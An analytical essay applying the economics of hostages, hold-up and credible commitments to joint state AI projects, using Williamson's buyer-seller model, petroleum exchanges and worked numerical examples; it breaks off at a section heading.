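# Mutual hostages and shared siting of data centers as commitments in joint AI projects

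## Why promises are not enough in a shared AI project

In a shared AI project, several states jointly fund, build and govern advanced artificial intelligence, combining money, computers and people that few of them could assemble alone. Once the AI works, one partner may gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, and the members that closed their own AI programs to join have the least to fall back on. One remedy from the economics of contracts is for each member to leave something valuable within its partners' reach, which it loses if it breaks its word. This "hostage", as economists call it, might be a data center on a partner's soil, a sum of money, or the member's own exposure to harm.

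Economists developed the theory of hostages for trade between companies. Very little published work applies it to AI, so most claims about hostages in an AI project are inferred from that theory. The other sources are a few concrete proposals and the record of older joint ventures between states.

### What the members pool, and what they give up

States pool their AI resources mainly to gain scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power, meaning a state with real influence in the world but far fewer AI resources than the two leaders, can match the United States or China alone. Training a leading model takes a great many specialized chips, data centers with the electricity to run them, and researchers and engineers who are hard to hire. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips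 can run it. A shared project therefore owns data centers that cannot be moved, each within reach of the host state's police and dependent on its power grid, and a file that could be stolen.

Members give up freedom of action as well as money. One detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would forbid members to train models above 10^27 computing operations unless the project approves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) A state that never had a serious program loses little under such a rule, but a state with working laboratories gives up a great deal and could not recover much of it on demand. Its researchers take other jobs, its chips go into the common pool or grow old, and its experience with very large training runs becomes outdated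 as the joint project moves ahead. Such a state is a disarmed partner, meaning a member that gave up its independent ability to build advanced AI.

As of early December 2026, no joint government project is building frontier models. American companies make the most powerful ones, as *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes. Some people advocate pooling resources to build rivals, but governments have so far founded forums, supply pacts and computing schemes instead. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip supply chains, had 24 members by late June, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The European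 Union signed the pact's declaration that month, and EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) adds that the EU's supercomputing agency will choose consortia in early 2027 to build up to seven large AI computing sites. Canada is joining the European supercomputer program, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). The closest thing to a shared AI project is EFAI, a public-private, non-profit laboratory that seven European countries have just launched in Paris. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a mix of public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start.

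### Hold-up

Hold-up means exploiting a partner that has already made commitments it cannot cheaply undo. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained the problem with a printing press. An owner installs a press to serve one publisher for an agreed $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and paying off the machine another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-best publisher would pay only $3,500 a day, and moving the machine elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The first publisher can plead hard times and cut its payment to a little over $3,500, and the owner does better to accept than to walk away. The owner could therefore lose up to $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher, the owner would go on printing for anything above $2,500 and could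 lose up to $3,000 a day.

Hold-up does not require bad faith at the start. Klein, in *Asset specificity and holdups*, argues against defining it by deceit. It can occur when something happens that the contract does not cover, and the party who could profit from it values the profit more than its reputation. A government may sign intending to keep its word, but its successor ten years later may face stakes that nobody imagined at the signing.

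Both works are about firms, but the logic carries over to a disarmed partner. This partner contributes chips and staff, refrains from building a rival, and gets a share in the best AI available in return. If it left the project, it would have to rent weaker AI or start again years behind. It is therefore better off accepting any demand that hurts it less than leaving would. Its partners can use this to demand, for example, more money, a smaller vote for the disarmed partner, or its silence on an unrelated foreign policy issue. Its position is probably worse than the press owner's in one respect, because the press owner's exposure is fixed once the machine is installed, while every advance in the joint AI widens the gap between staying and leaving.

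The fear of hold-up is harmful even if no hold-up occurs. Klein and colleagues point out that a publisher that fears hold-up may keep standby presses it would otherwise not need, and that parties invest less in anything that would lock them in. States would presumably behave the same way, for example by keeping a reserve of chips or a national laboratory running at reduced capacity. Such backups would reduce the savings that pooling was supposed to bring. Worse, a partner that discovered them could easily take them for preparation to break the deal.

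### Ways to renege

Reneging means breaking the agreement for one's own gain. The most blatant way is to seize the joint data centers. The host, the state where a data center stands, can send soldiers or simply serve an order on the operator. Forethought describes the fear that the United States would take full control of the data centers after the project has created AGI. The host gains most from seizure at that point, because its partners have already spent their money and the product exists.

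A partner could instead copy the weights. The original stays where it was, so the others may not notice for a long time, and they cannot take the copy back once they do. A copy is worth little to a state without the chips to run it, so the members with the most computing power on their own soil have the most to gain from theft.

Whoever controls the machines, or the company that runs them, can cut off a partner's access without stealing anything. Something similar happened in June 2026, although it involved a private company's products and not a shared project. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend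 access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Less than two weeks earlier, as Winter-Levy recounts, Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the restrictions ended on June 30. The interruption lasted only eighteen days, and Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding, but a single letter was enough to cut off foreign governments that had just received access, and they had no vote on it.

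A partner could also force a change in the AI's goals, so that it still answers everyone but favors one member. Of the four ways, this may be the hardest to detect. Forethought's draft treaty puts constraints on the AI's goals to a two-thirds vote, such as a rule against loyalty to any single country or person. But the people who run the training can change the goals without a vote. A government that can make a company switch off a model within hours can probably also make it retrain one, and the retrained model might look much the same to the partners who use it.

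### Why courts and treaties enforce so little

Klein and colleagues describe two forces that hold parties to a long-term contract: an outside institution, usually the state, that enforces the written terms, and the prospect of losing future business.

Powerful states have no such institution above them. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. If the losing side ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other states hold vetoes. In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels against the Nicaraguan government and mining the country's waters. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance.

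A project could write enforcement into its own charter, but a member with enough votes could block it. Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the votes to enforce the agreement and gives the United States 52% of the equity on which votes depend. The other members, with at most 48% between them, could not pass a measure against the United States even if they were unanimous.

Promises are also hard to enforce quickly. If a press owner threatens to pull out a newspaper's press in breach of contract, the threat is illegal, but Klein and colleagues think it works because the newspaper would suffer heavy losses within days and litigation is slow. Similarly, a state that seized a data center full of running AI could do a great deal before any tribunal met.

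Written terms also have gaps, and terms that protect one side can expose the other. Klein's example is General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy all its closed car bodies from one supplier, Fisher Body, for ten years at a cost-plus price. The promise made it safe for Fisher to build the factories. Three years later General Motors wanted body plants next to its own assembly lines, which the contract did not cover. Fisher resisted until General Motors, which had little choice because it was bound to a single supplier, put up half of the extra capital. General Motors solved the problem in 1926 by buying the rest of Fisher. Sovereign states cannot buy each other out. A treaty on advanced AI would also have to anticipate the abilities of systems that do not exist yet, which seems much harder than anticipating where a car maker will want its plants.

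The economist Ronald Coase held that firms' need for future business usually keeps opportunism in check, and Klein agrees that reputation and contract terms together handle most cases. Allied states have even more at stake than firms because they trade, share intelligence and defend one another, and a government that cheated on AI would put all of that at risk. This is a serious reason to think that promises between allies count for something, but it holds only while the cheater still needs its allies, and sole control of very advanced AI might make a state need them less.

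### Commitments and threats

A credible commitment is a promise backed by an arrangement that makes keeping the promise the better choice for whoever made it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a partner gains 10 by staying in the project and 15 by reneging. Signing an agreement to stay changes neither number. If the partner would also lose something worth 6 by reneging, it would gain only 9, so it stays.

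A threat is credible when the party making it has both the means and the motive to carry it out. Oliver Williamson, the economist who developed the model of hostages in trade, associated threats with rivals and commitments with partners who want to protect an exchange. Published advice to middle powers relies heavily on threats. Forethought suggests that chip-producing countries could threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines to bring the United States into a joint project, and Winter-Levy recommends finding chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Such leverage may well help, but a state that carries out this kind of threat loses its own sales, and a disarmed partner may have little left to threaten with.

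In making a commitment, the stronger party limits its own freedom before it is tempted to break the agreement. It has a reason to do so, because the weaker states may otherwise refuse to give up their programs. Commitments and threats overlap, because a state that puts an asset within its partners' reach gives them a credible threat against itself.

Three devices could help hold members of a shared AI project to their promises. A member can place valuable assets, especially data centers, in its partners' territory, where the partners can seize them or shut them down if the member breaks its promises. It can post a bond, which is money it deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement. Or the members can remain vulnerable to one another, so that each can badly hurt the others and none can prevent it. Forethought's newsletter mentions a version in which the United States puts its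 data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

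## Williamson's model of hostages in trade

A party that stands to lose something by breaking its word is a safer partner, and others should be willing to deal with it on better terms. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, built a small model of this idea with a buyer and a seller. The giver puts up a hostage, and the holder controls it. The hostage is worth h to the giver and a fraction α (alpha) of h to the holder.

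### Private ordering

Williamson thought that companies mostly protect their deals and settle their disputes themselves, which he called private ordering. Lawyers and economists often assumed instead that courts enforce every promise cheaply and with full knowledge of the facts, a view he called legal centralism. If courts did so, hostages would be pointless. One example of private ordering is a thirty-two-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. The companies expected their contract to have gaps and mistakes. If the contract price drifted more than ten percent from the market price, that counted as a hardship, and they had sixty days to agree on a remedy before the matter went to arbitration. Courts were reserved for serious abuses.

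The model leaves out courts entirely. This is a simplification for companies, but it is nearly accurate for powerful states, which have no court above them.

Other economists had explained that deals can survive without courts because a party that cheats loses future business. This explanation requires a relationship with no known end. If both sides know which round is the last, neither loses future business by cheating in it. Neither side then has a reason to behave well in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start. A hostage can work even in a single exchange, because a party that cheats loses the hostage itself and not just later business. This makes hostages attractive for a shared AI project, where a state about to gain sole control of very advanced AI might well think it had reached the last round.

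### A buyer who may cancel

The model has two periods. In the first, a buyer orders one unit of a product, knowing only that it will be worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the second, the buyer learns what the product is worth and confirms or cancels the order. The seller produces only after a confirmation.

The seller can use either of two technologies. A general technology costs v1 per unit, and the seller can put all of its resources to other uses if the buyer cancels. A specialized technology requires an unrecoverable investment k before the buyer decides whether to cancel, and then costs only v2 per unit. The seller has a reason to consider the specialized technology only if k + v2 is less than v1, which makes it cheaper whenever the sale goes through. With invented values of v1 = 0.6, v2 = 0.2 and k = 0.15, a completed sale costs 0.6 with the general technology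 and 0.35 with the specialized one.

The benchmark is a merger of the two firms. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explained why specialized assets encourage firms to merge. Ordinary market contracts work well when assets are easy to put to other uses. But as two firms come to depend on each other, failing to adjust together becomes more costly, and common ownership starts to work better than contracts.

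A merged firm produces whenever the product turns out to be worth more than it costs to make. If that cost is v, the chance of production is 1 − v and the average gain per unit produced is (1 − v)/2, so the expected gain is (1 − v)²/2. The general technology yields 0.4²/2 = 0.08. The specialized one yields 0.8²/2 = 0.32, minus the 0.15 already spent, which leaves 0.17. The merged firm therefore chooses the specialized technology, and would do so for any k below 0.24, the difference between 0.32 and 0.08.

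Merging has its own costs, mainly because managers who no longer keep their unit's profits have less reason to work hard. Sovereign states cannot merge, so they would need a contract that lets two separate parties reach the same 0.17.

### Three contracts

The model assumes that many sellers compete for the order and that each accepts any contract on which it expects to break even.

Suppose the buyer pays for the specialized equipment, keeps ownership, and lends it to whichever seller bids lowest. The seller has nothing at risk and bids its production cost, 0.2, so the buyer gets the full 0.17. This works for equipment such as dies, the shaped tools that stamp out metal parts, because the buyer can take them back and give them to another seller. It fails when the investment is a building on a particular site or people's skills. A disarmed partner's sacrifice can't be transferred either, because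 no other state can own the national AI program that the partner did not build.

If the seller makes the investment with no protection, it has to recover k through the price. The buyer confirms only if the product is worth more than the price p, which happens with probability 1 − p. The seller breaks even when

(1 − p)p = (1 − p)v2 + k, or p = v2 + k/(1 − p).

With the example's figures, this equation has two solutions, 0.5 and 0.7, and competition among sellers leads to the lower one. The buyer's expected gain is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, which is more than the 0.08 from the general technology but 0.045 less than a merged firm would earn. The shortfall comes entirely from cancelled orders. If the product turns out to be worth 0.4, for example, the buyer refuses to pay 0.5 for it, although the seller could make it for 0.2. This waste occurs whenever the product is worth between 0.2 and 0.5, which happens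 30% of the time.

With larger investments, the unprotected contract fails completely. A higher price earns the seller more per sale but drives away orders, and the most the seller can recover in the example is 0.16, at p = 0.6. If k were 0.2, a merged firm would still build the specialized plant, but an unprotected seller would not build it at any price. By the same logic, a state might refuse to give up its AI program however generous the terms looked, because it could not rely on its partners to stay and pay.

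Now let the buyer post a hostage. If it confirms, it pays p and gets the product. If it cancels, it loses something worth h, and the seller receives something worth αh. The buyer therefore confirms whenever the product is worth more than m = p − h, since taking a small loss on the purchase is better than losing the hostage. The seller breaks even when

(1 − m)p + mαh = (1 − m)v2 + k.

If the hostage is worth exactly as much as the seller's investment (h = k), and as much to the seller as to the buyer (α = 1), then p = v2 + k and m = v2. In the example, the price is 0.35, and the buyer confirms whenever the product is worth more than 0.2, as a merged firm would. The buyer purchases 80% of the time and gets a product worth 0.6 on average, so it gains an average of 0.25 per purchase. This adds 0.20 to its expected gain. In the other 20% of cases it loses the hostage, worth 0.15, which subtracts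 0.03. Its expected net gain is 0.17, the same as under a merger.

| Arrangement | Price | Buyer confirms if worth exceeds | Chance of trade | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technology | 0.60 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Specialized, buyer owns the equipment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.17 |
| Specialized, seller unprotected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Specialized, buyer posts a hostage | 0.35 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.17 |
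| Merged firm | none | 0.20 | 80% | 0.17 |

Even with the hostage, the buyer cancels one time in five, and it should, because the product is then worth less than it costs to make. The hostage discourages the buyer from cancelling when the product is worth making, but does not forbid it. Members of a shared AI project would probably want a stronger safeguard, since they would rather prevent a seizure of the joint AI than be compensated for it.

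### Why the giver gains

In the model, the whole gain from the hostage goes to the buyer, who posts it. Competition keeps the seller's expected profit at zero under every contract, so the buyer receives the extra 0.045. It gains because its promise to pay for cancellations lowers the price from 0.5 to 0.35. Once it has signed, the buyer would prefer to have less at stake, but the seller would have charged more if the buyer had offered a smaller hostage or one the seller valued less.

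Williamson made the same point with franchises. Suppose an inventor sells a business idea outright to independent shops, each with its own territory, and many customers turn out to be travelers who judge every shop by the reputation of the whole chain. Each shop can then save money by cutting quality, while the damage to the chain's reputation falls mostly on the others. The inventor has already been paid and does not care. The shop owners themselves then have reason to hire someone to inspect them and to post hostages that they lose if they cheat, even though no powerful party forces them to.

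One such hostage involves land. A chain can require its shops to rent their sites from it on short leases, so that a shop that cheats loses its site and whatever it built there. The economists Victor Goldberg and John Erickson described a similar deal in industry, in which a producer sold coke, a carbon fuel, for about a quarter of the market price to a processor whose plant stood on the producer's land. Goldberg and Erickson suspected that the rent was above the market rate and that the deal was meant to make the processor honor its commitments. The owner of a data center on a partner's territory would be in much the same position as the processor.

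In a shared AI project, a disarmed partner resembles the seller, because it gives up something it cannot recover. The strongest member resembles the buyer, because it may later find that staying is worth less than leaving. If the analogy holds, the strongest member has a selfish reason to post a hostage, because without one the weaker states would demand more money or more votes to join.

The model assumes that the hostage passes to the seller on breach, and leaves out the holder's decision whether to keep or return it. Game theorists would require that decision to be in the holder's interest when it is made. If the holder does better by returning the hostage, the threat to keep it doesn't deter breach, but if it does better by keeping the hostage, it may do so even when its partner did nothing wrong. *Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) later treated hostages explicitly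 as a game and tested some scenarios empirically. The gap in Williamson's model is serious for states because no third party would carry out the transfer for them.

### Reciprocal exposure

Money has the advantage of being worth the same to both sides, but Williamson saw three weaknesses in using it as a hostage. The seller may contrive a breach to keep the money, the buyer cannot easily check how much the seller really invested, and the two sides can still haggle over whatever the contract left out. He therefore looked for safeguards that neither side has to hand over to the other.

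The buyer can partly solve this problem by making a specialized investment of its own. A buyer that has already built a sales network useful only for one product has lower remaining costs, so it will confirm orders in worse conditions than a buyer without such a network. Sellers can see this and will offer that buyer a better price. Sellers still bear an uncompensated loss when the buyer cancels, so the result falls short of what a merger would achieve.

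The shortfall can disappear if the firms sell to each other. Suppose each builds a specialized plant to supply the other, and both understand that if one stops buying, the other will too. A firm that continues to trade buys at the agreed price p and resells for r, gaining r − p. It also gains p − v2 on its own sale. Its total gain is r − v2, which does not depend on p.

In the running example, suppose the price is 0.35 and the product turns out to be worth only 0.25. A firm that only buys and has no hostage at stake would cancel, because it would lose 0.10 by taking delivery. A firm that also sells loses the same 0.10 on its purchase but earns 0.15 on its sale. It comes out 0.05 ahead and continues, which is efficient because the product costs only 0.2 to make.

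If the deal collapses, each firm keeps its own plant, but the plant loses most of its value because its main customer is gone. Neither side holds the other's property, so neither can profit by inventing a breach. This is the main advantage of reciprocal exposure over a bond. Economists had also shown that partners may choose specialized technology to commit themselves to each other, even if it makes them no more productive together, but only where long-term contracts are not feasible. In *Specificity Revisited*, Ellman (2006) proved that specialized technology can be the best choice even with long-term contracts, because it eases a limit on such contracts, which is that any money one partner forfeits must go to the other. His result holds only under certain conditions, including some cases in which both partners invest.

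The balance between the partners' commitments matters. Suppose one firm uses the general technology, at a cost of 0.6, while its partner has sunk money in a specialized plant. The flexible firm wants to stop whenever the product is worth less than 0.6, but its partner wants to continue unless the value falls below 0.2. They disagree in 40% of cases, and the flexible firm can leave in all of them. A state that joined a shared AI project but kept its own laboratories running would have the same advantage over a partner that had given up its own.

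### Petroleum exchanges

Williamson's main example was trade between rival oil companies. In Canada, Imperial Oil supplied Shell with fuel in the Maritime provinces on the Atlantic coast, and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. Refineries have to be large to produce fuel cheaply, so each region could support only a few, and a company that wanted to sell everywhere had to get some of its fuel from competitors. Savings on transport explain why rivals would trade, but not why the same two companies supplied each other, since a central market could have matched buyers with sellers just as well.

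The Canadian government's competition investigator saw the exchanges as a tool of monopoly. In a study submitted in 1981, he objected in particular to what the industry called an entry fee. A Gulf Oil document compared the business to a card game open to any player that had paid its ante, which was capital for refining, distributing and selling. Companies that had not invested enough got no fuel or got it on worse terms. Shell's papers described its Montreal investment as an investment in the Maritimes "by exchange", which meant that it had paid the fee.

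Williamson read the same documents as evidence of hostages. A company that supplies a rival on a large scale builds a bigger refinery than it otherwise would, and is left with idle capacity if the rival stops buying. A rival whose own refinery is tied to the exchange has a similar amount to lose, so it deserves the lower price, 0.35 in the example, while a company that has risked nothing should expect to pay about 0.5.

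Williamson interpreted the limits on growth in a similar way, though less confidently. When Imperial renewed its agreement with Shell in 1972, it added a price penalty if Shell grew faster than normal, and it generally barred Shell from bringing in fuel from other suppliers to serve the Maritimes. A partner that outgrows an exchange can build its own refinery and leave, so such limits help keep the two sides equally exposed. A company that only wanted to divide up the market would demand the same limits, and Williamson accepted that both motives could be at work. He thought the hostage explanation was most plausible for long-term exchanges that take up a large part of a refinery's capacity, in places where the amounts traded are too small to justify a separate plant.

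The case ended mostly in the refiners' favor. The investigator had asked for a near-ban on reciprocal agreements, but the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission's *Competition in the Canadian Petroleum Industry* (1986) found no evidence of collusion and no need for a general ban. It concluded that supply agreements between refiners, including long-term reciprocal ones, can reduce the risk and cost of adding or closing capacity. It also found that a preference for reciprocal deals may sometimes make entry more expensive for regional refiners. Its conclusions were less certain for an industry with little or no growth.

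This is decent evidence that exchanges made large investments safer. It is weaker evidence for the hostage mechanism, because the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission was judging the effect on competition, not why each refiner kept its commitments. The refiners could also sue each other in Canadian courts, an option that states in a shared AI project would not have.

### Assumptions that states building AI would break

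The parties in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average results. Few governments treat national security that way, and a cautious seller should value the hostage more than the model implies. Without it, the seller in the example breaks even only on average, gaining 0.15 half the time and losing 0.15 the other half, whereas with it the seller ends at exactly zero whether or not the buyer cancels. But this insurance works only if the hostage can make up for the loss. If a disarmed partner faced a hostile state with far better AI, owning that state's data center would do little to compensate it.

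The party giving the hostage gets the whole benefit because sellers compete with each other. Very few states could contribute much to a leading AI project, so each of them could bargain for a share of the benefit or for all of it. Williamson noted that his main results still hold if sellers insist on some fixed profit, so a hostage would still increase the total benefit. But if weaker states are so afraid of being left behind that they would join without any safeguard, the strongest member has little reason to offer one.

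The model also assumes that both sides know k and h and can see whether the buyer has taken delivery. A government that closes its AI program can only guess what independence would have been worth ten years later, and it has an incentive to exaggerate that value, so its partners cannot reliably set h equal to k. They also may not know whether a breach has occurred, because a secret copy of the model weights is less obvious than a cancelled order. A hostage deters only breaches that its holder can detect.

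Finally, the model has only two periods. The seller invests once, the buyer decides once, and the product is never worth more than 1. A shared AI project would run for many years, and its members could reconsider at any point. A disarmed partner's sacrifice would grow over those years, so a hostage that matched k at signing might cover only a fraction of the sacrifice five years later. The giver would have to keep adding to the hostage, or the partners would have to start with one that seemed far too large.

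## What a hostage must be worth, and to whom

In the model of trade between companies, the seller automatically receives the hostage when the buyer cancels. Between states, the holder has to decide whether to take the hostage, so the hostage's value to the holder matters as well as its value to the giver.

### Hostages, collateral, bonds and sunk investments

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) describes two ways a new employee can reassure an employer who is about to pay for their training. The employee can sign a contract to repay part of the cost if they leave early, or buy a house near the job, which makes it expensive to leave for a distant employer. Both make quitting more expensive, but the employer gets money back only under the contract.

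Scholars differ on which of these pledges are hostages. Parisi (2017), in a dictionary of law and economics, reserves the word for a pledge that its giver values and the other side values little or not at all. If both sides value it about equally, it is collateral. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, counted a pledge as a hostage at any α from 0 to 1, where α is its value to the holder as a fraction of its value to the owner. Collateral is then a hostage with an α near 1. He ruled out an α above 1 because a holder that valued the pledge more than its owner did could buy it. Williamson's broader sense suits states better. In that sense, a hostage is anything that a party values and will lose to its partner, or through its partner, if it reneges.

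A bond is money, which is worth about the same to both sides, so its α is about 1. The α of a data center abroad depends on the host. A host with spare electricity, skilled engineers and a copy of the model weights could use the data center almost as well as its owner, while a host without them could at best sell it.

A partner can destroy most of a sunk investment's value by ending the relationship, but nobody holds the investment as security, and the partner cannot take it. An example is a refinery that an oil company enlarges to supply a rival.

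A hostage can be a secret instead of property. Raub repeats an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his captive, but fears that the captive will go straight to the police. The captive's promise to stay silent does not reassure him by itself. So the captive confesses to a crime of his own or, if he has none to confess, commits one in front of the kidnapper. If the captive breaks his promise, the kidnapper will reveal the crime, even though he gains nothing from revealing it.

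### Three conditions

The following three conditions adapt Williamson's model, and the game theory that came after it, to partners that no court has authority over. No single work sets out all three.

- Deterrence: q·h ≥ g. Here g is what the giver would gain by reneging, h is what the hostage is worth to the giver, and q is the chance that its partners detect the breach and punish it.
- Restraint: α·h ≤ c + h′. The left side is what the holder would gain by taking the hostage without cause. On the right, c is what continued cooperation is worth to the holder, and h′ is the value of any hostage that the holder has itself given.
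- Execution: after a breach, the holder must be better off carrying out the forfeiture than letting it go.

Raub's simplest model illustrates the deterrence condition. One player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honor or abuse that trust. The second player gains more from abuse, so the first refuses to trust and both miss the gain from cooperating. If the second player posts a hostage before the game starts, and the hostage is worth more to its giver than the extra gain from abuse, the first player can safely trust and the second will honor the trust. The giver always loses the hostage after an abuse, so q is 1.

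In the figures used earlier, a partner gained 10 by staying in the project and 15 by reneging, so g is 5, and a hostage worth 6 is enough if punishment is certain. If the partner thinks it has an even chance of getting away with the breach, the hostage must be worth 10. Some breaches are much easier to detect than others. Seizing a joint data center with soldiers would be obvious, but secretly copying the model weights might have only a 10% chance of being discovered. Deterring that would take a hostage worth 50, five times what the partner gains by staying in the project. Improving detection is probably easier than finding such a valuable hostage, because doubling q deters a breach as much as doubling h.

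A giver may refuse to post a very large hostage if it could lose the hostage without cheating. Raub's simple model leaves out this risk, so it implies that people would post hostages of any size, which he found implausible. *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (Raub 2004) therefore builds a richer model in which things can go wrong although nobody cheated. For example, an employee may fall ill, and the employer then loses its investment. If the giver forfeits the hostage even in such cases, there is a limit to what it will put up, and the limit depends on how much it gains from the relationship. This fits employers' practice, since contracts that make employees repay training costs usually cover only part of those costs.

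False alarms would have the same effect in a shared AI project. An outside thief might steal the weights and leave evidence that implicates a member, or a technical fault might look like sabotage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest member has a 5% chance of losing its hostage by mistake, while a member that copies the weights has a 10% chance of losing it. Copying then raises the risk by only five percentage points, so to outweigh a gain of 5, the hostage must be worth 100 instead of the 50 that would be enough without false alarms. An honest member would lose 5 on average, half of the 10 it gains from the project, so joining would still be worthwhile. But if the chance of a false alarm were 8%, copying would raise the risk by only two points. The hostage would have to be worth 250, and an honest member would lose 20 on average, twice what it gains. When false alarms are this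 common, no hostage can deter copying and still make joining worthwhile for honest members, so the project needs to improve its inspectors before it increases the hostages.

### A holder that takes the hostage anyway

A deposit makes a buyer more reliable but gives the seller more reason to cheat, as Friedman explains in *The Hostage Problem*. In his example, I agree to buy a hundred bushels of your rice next month at ten dollars each, and you worry that I will refuse the delivery if someone offers me rice at eight. If I pay you part of the price in advance, you could keep my deposit and sell the rice to someone else. A deposit from you to me would only give me the temptation to cheat instead. Friedman's alternative is for me to send you my eldest son as a guest until I have paid, because I would lose a great deal if you kept him and you would gain nothing.

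The expropriation hazard is the risk that the holder takes the hostage even though the giver kept its word. The holder can create a pretext by provoking a breach. Williamson drew on legal scholars who had described how one party can do this while obeying the letter of the contract, for example by withholding information the other side needs or by doing only the bare minimum when the job calls for initiative. This conduct is hard to detect and even harder to prove. A host could do much the same to a partner's data center by delaying permits and power connections until the partner missed a deadline.

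Whether a holder takes a hostage depends on what it would lose by doing so. Suppose a hostage is worth 10 to its giver and 8 to its holder, and continued cooperation is worth 5 to the holder. The holder comes out 3 ahead by taking the hostage. If the holder has also given a hostage that is worth 4 to it, it would lose 9 to gain 8, so it leaves the first hostage alone. This assumes that the wronged partner would take the second hostage in return.

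Williamson thought the hazard was especially great where the supplier kept the specialized equipment and could use it to enter the buyer's own business. The equipment would then keep its value without the buyer, and the supplier would also have the hostage. A host in a shared AI project might be in that position. If it has a partner's chips, trained staff and a copy of the weights, it can run the AI alone. It then has little to gain from further cooperation, just when the hostage is most valuable.

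### The ugly princess

An attractive hostage may tempt its holder to keep it, so Parisi concludes that the giver should choose an unattractive one. Parisi's example, credited to Williamson, is a king under siege who must hand over one of his two daughters. He gives up the uglier one because his enemies will be less inclined to run off with her.

Williamson gave this advice for a special case in which buyers were unlikely to cancel orders, but some were bad credit risks that sellers wanted to avoid. A seller could ask every buyer for a hostage and deal only with those that agreed. This is screening, or using the hostage to learn what kind of partner a buyer is before the deal begins. The seller has no other use for the hostage, so one that is worth nothing to the seller (α = 0) works well and spares the buyer the risk of expropriation. Williamson's example is a king who must give one of his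 two daughters as a hostage and loves both equally. His choice affects only what the hostage is worth to the enemy, not how much he has at stake.

Screening works because a reliable partner expects to lose less by posting a hostage than an unreliable one does. If joining a project is worth 5 to any state and the required hostage is worth 10, a state that intends to stay, and thinks it has a 5% chance of losing the hostage, expects to lose 0.5 and joins. A state that intends to leave puts the chance at 80%, expects to lose 8, and stays away. Raub's model gives a similar result, but there the partners differ in what they give up merely by posting the hostage, and reliable ones reveal themselves only if they give up less. For example, an employee who buys a house near the job gives up bargaining power with other employers, but someone who neither has nor expects other offers loses nothing by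 this.

States can learn less than sellers can from screening partners for sincerity, because even a sincere government cannot guarantee what its successor will do. Members of a shared AI project therefore need hostages mainly for bonding, which means giving a partner a reason to keep its word later, whatever it intended at the start.

For bonding, Williamson wanted α to be 1, meaning that the hostage is worth as much to the seller as to the buyer. Sellers that worry about cancelled orders charge more if the hostage is worthless to them. In the running example from his model, the seller invests 0.15 in a specialized plant and can then make the product for 0.2, and the buyer posts a hostage worth 0.15. The lowest price at which the seller breaks even is 0.35 if α is 1 and 0.40 if the hostage is worthless to the seller.

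| Arrangement | Price | Chance of trade | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostage | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Hostage worthless to the seller (α = 0) | 0.40 | 75% | 0.131 |
| Hostage worth its full value to the seller (α = 1) | 0.35 | 80% | 0.17 |

A hostage that is worthless to the seller still gets the buyer to complete the purchase three times out of four, but the buyer gains almost nothing from posting it. In the remaining quarter of cases, the buyer loses 0.15 and nobody receives it. With an α of 1, the seller receives that 0.15 and compensates the buyer by charging a lower price up front.

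This argument for a high α assumes that some breaches will happen. Williamson's buyer cancels one time in five even under the best contract, and should. The members of a shared AI project would want nobody ever to seize the joint AI. If the hostage deters every breach, it never changes hands, so its value to the holder does not affect the terms. But a disarmed partner is unlikely to count on perfect deterrence. It will want a hostage it can use if the deal collapses, and a wrecked data center would be of no use to it.

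A high α increases the expropriation hazard and a low one leaves the victim with nothing, so any choice is a compromise. Williamson listed several, including hostages that cover only part of the victim's loss and reciprocal arrangements in which each side has something at risk. Reciprocity looks more promising for states because, by the restraint condition, a state that has given up a valuable hostage of its own can safely be trusted with one it would like to keep.

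### King Stephen and the young William Marshal

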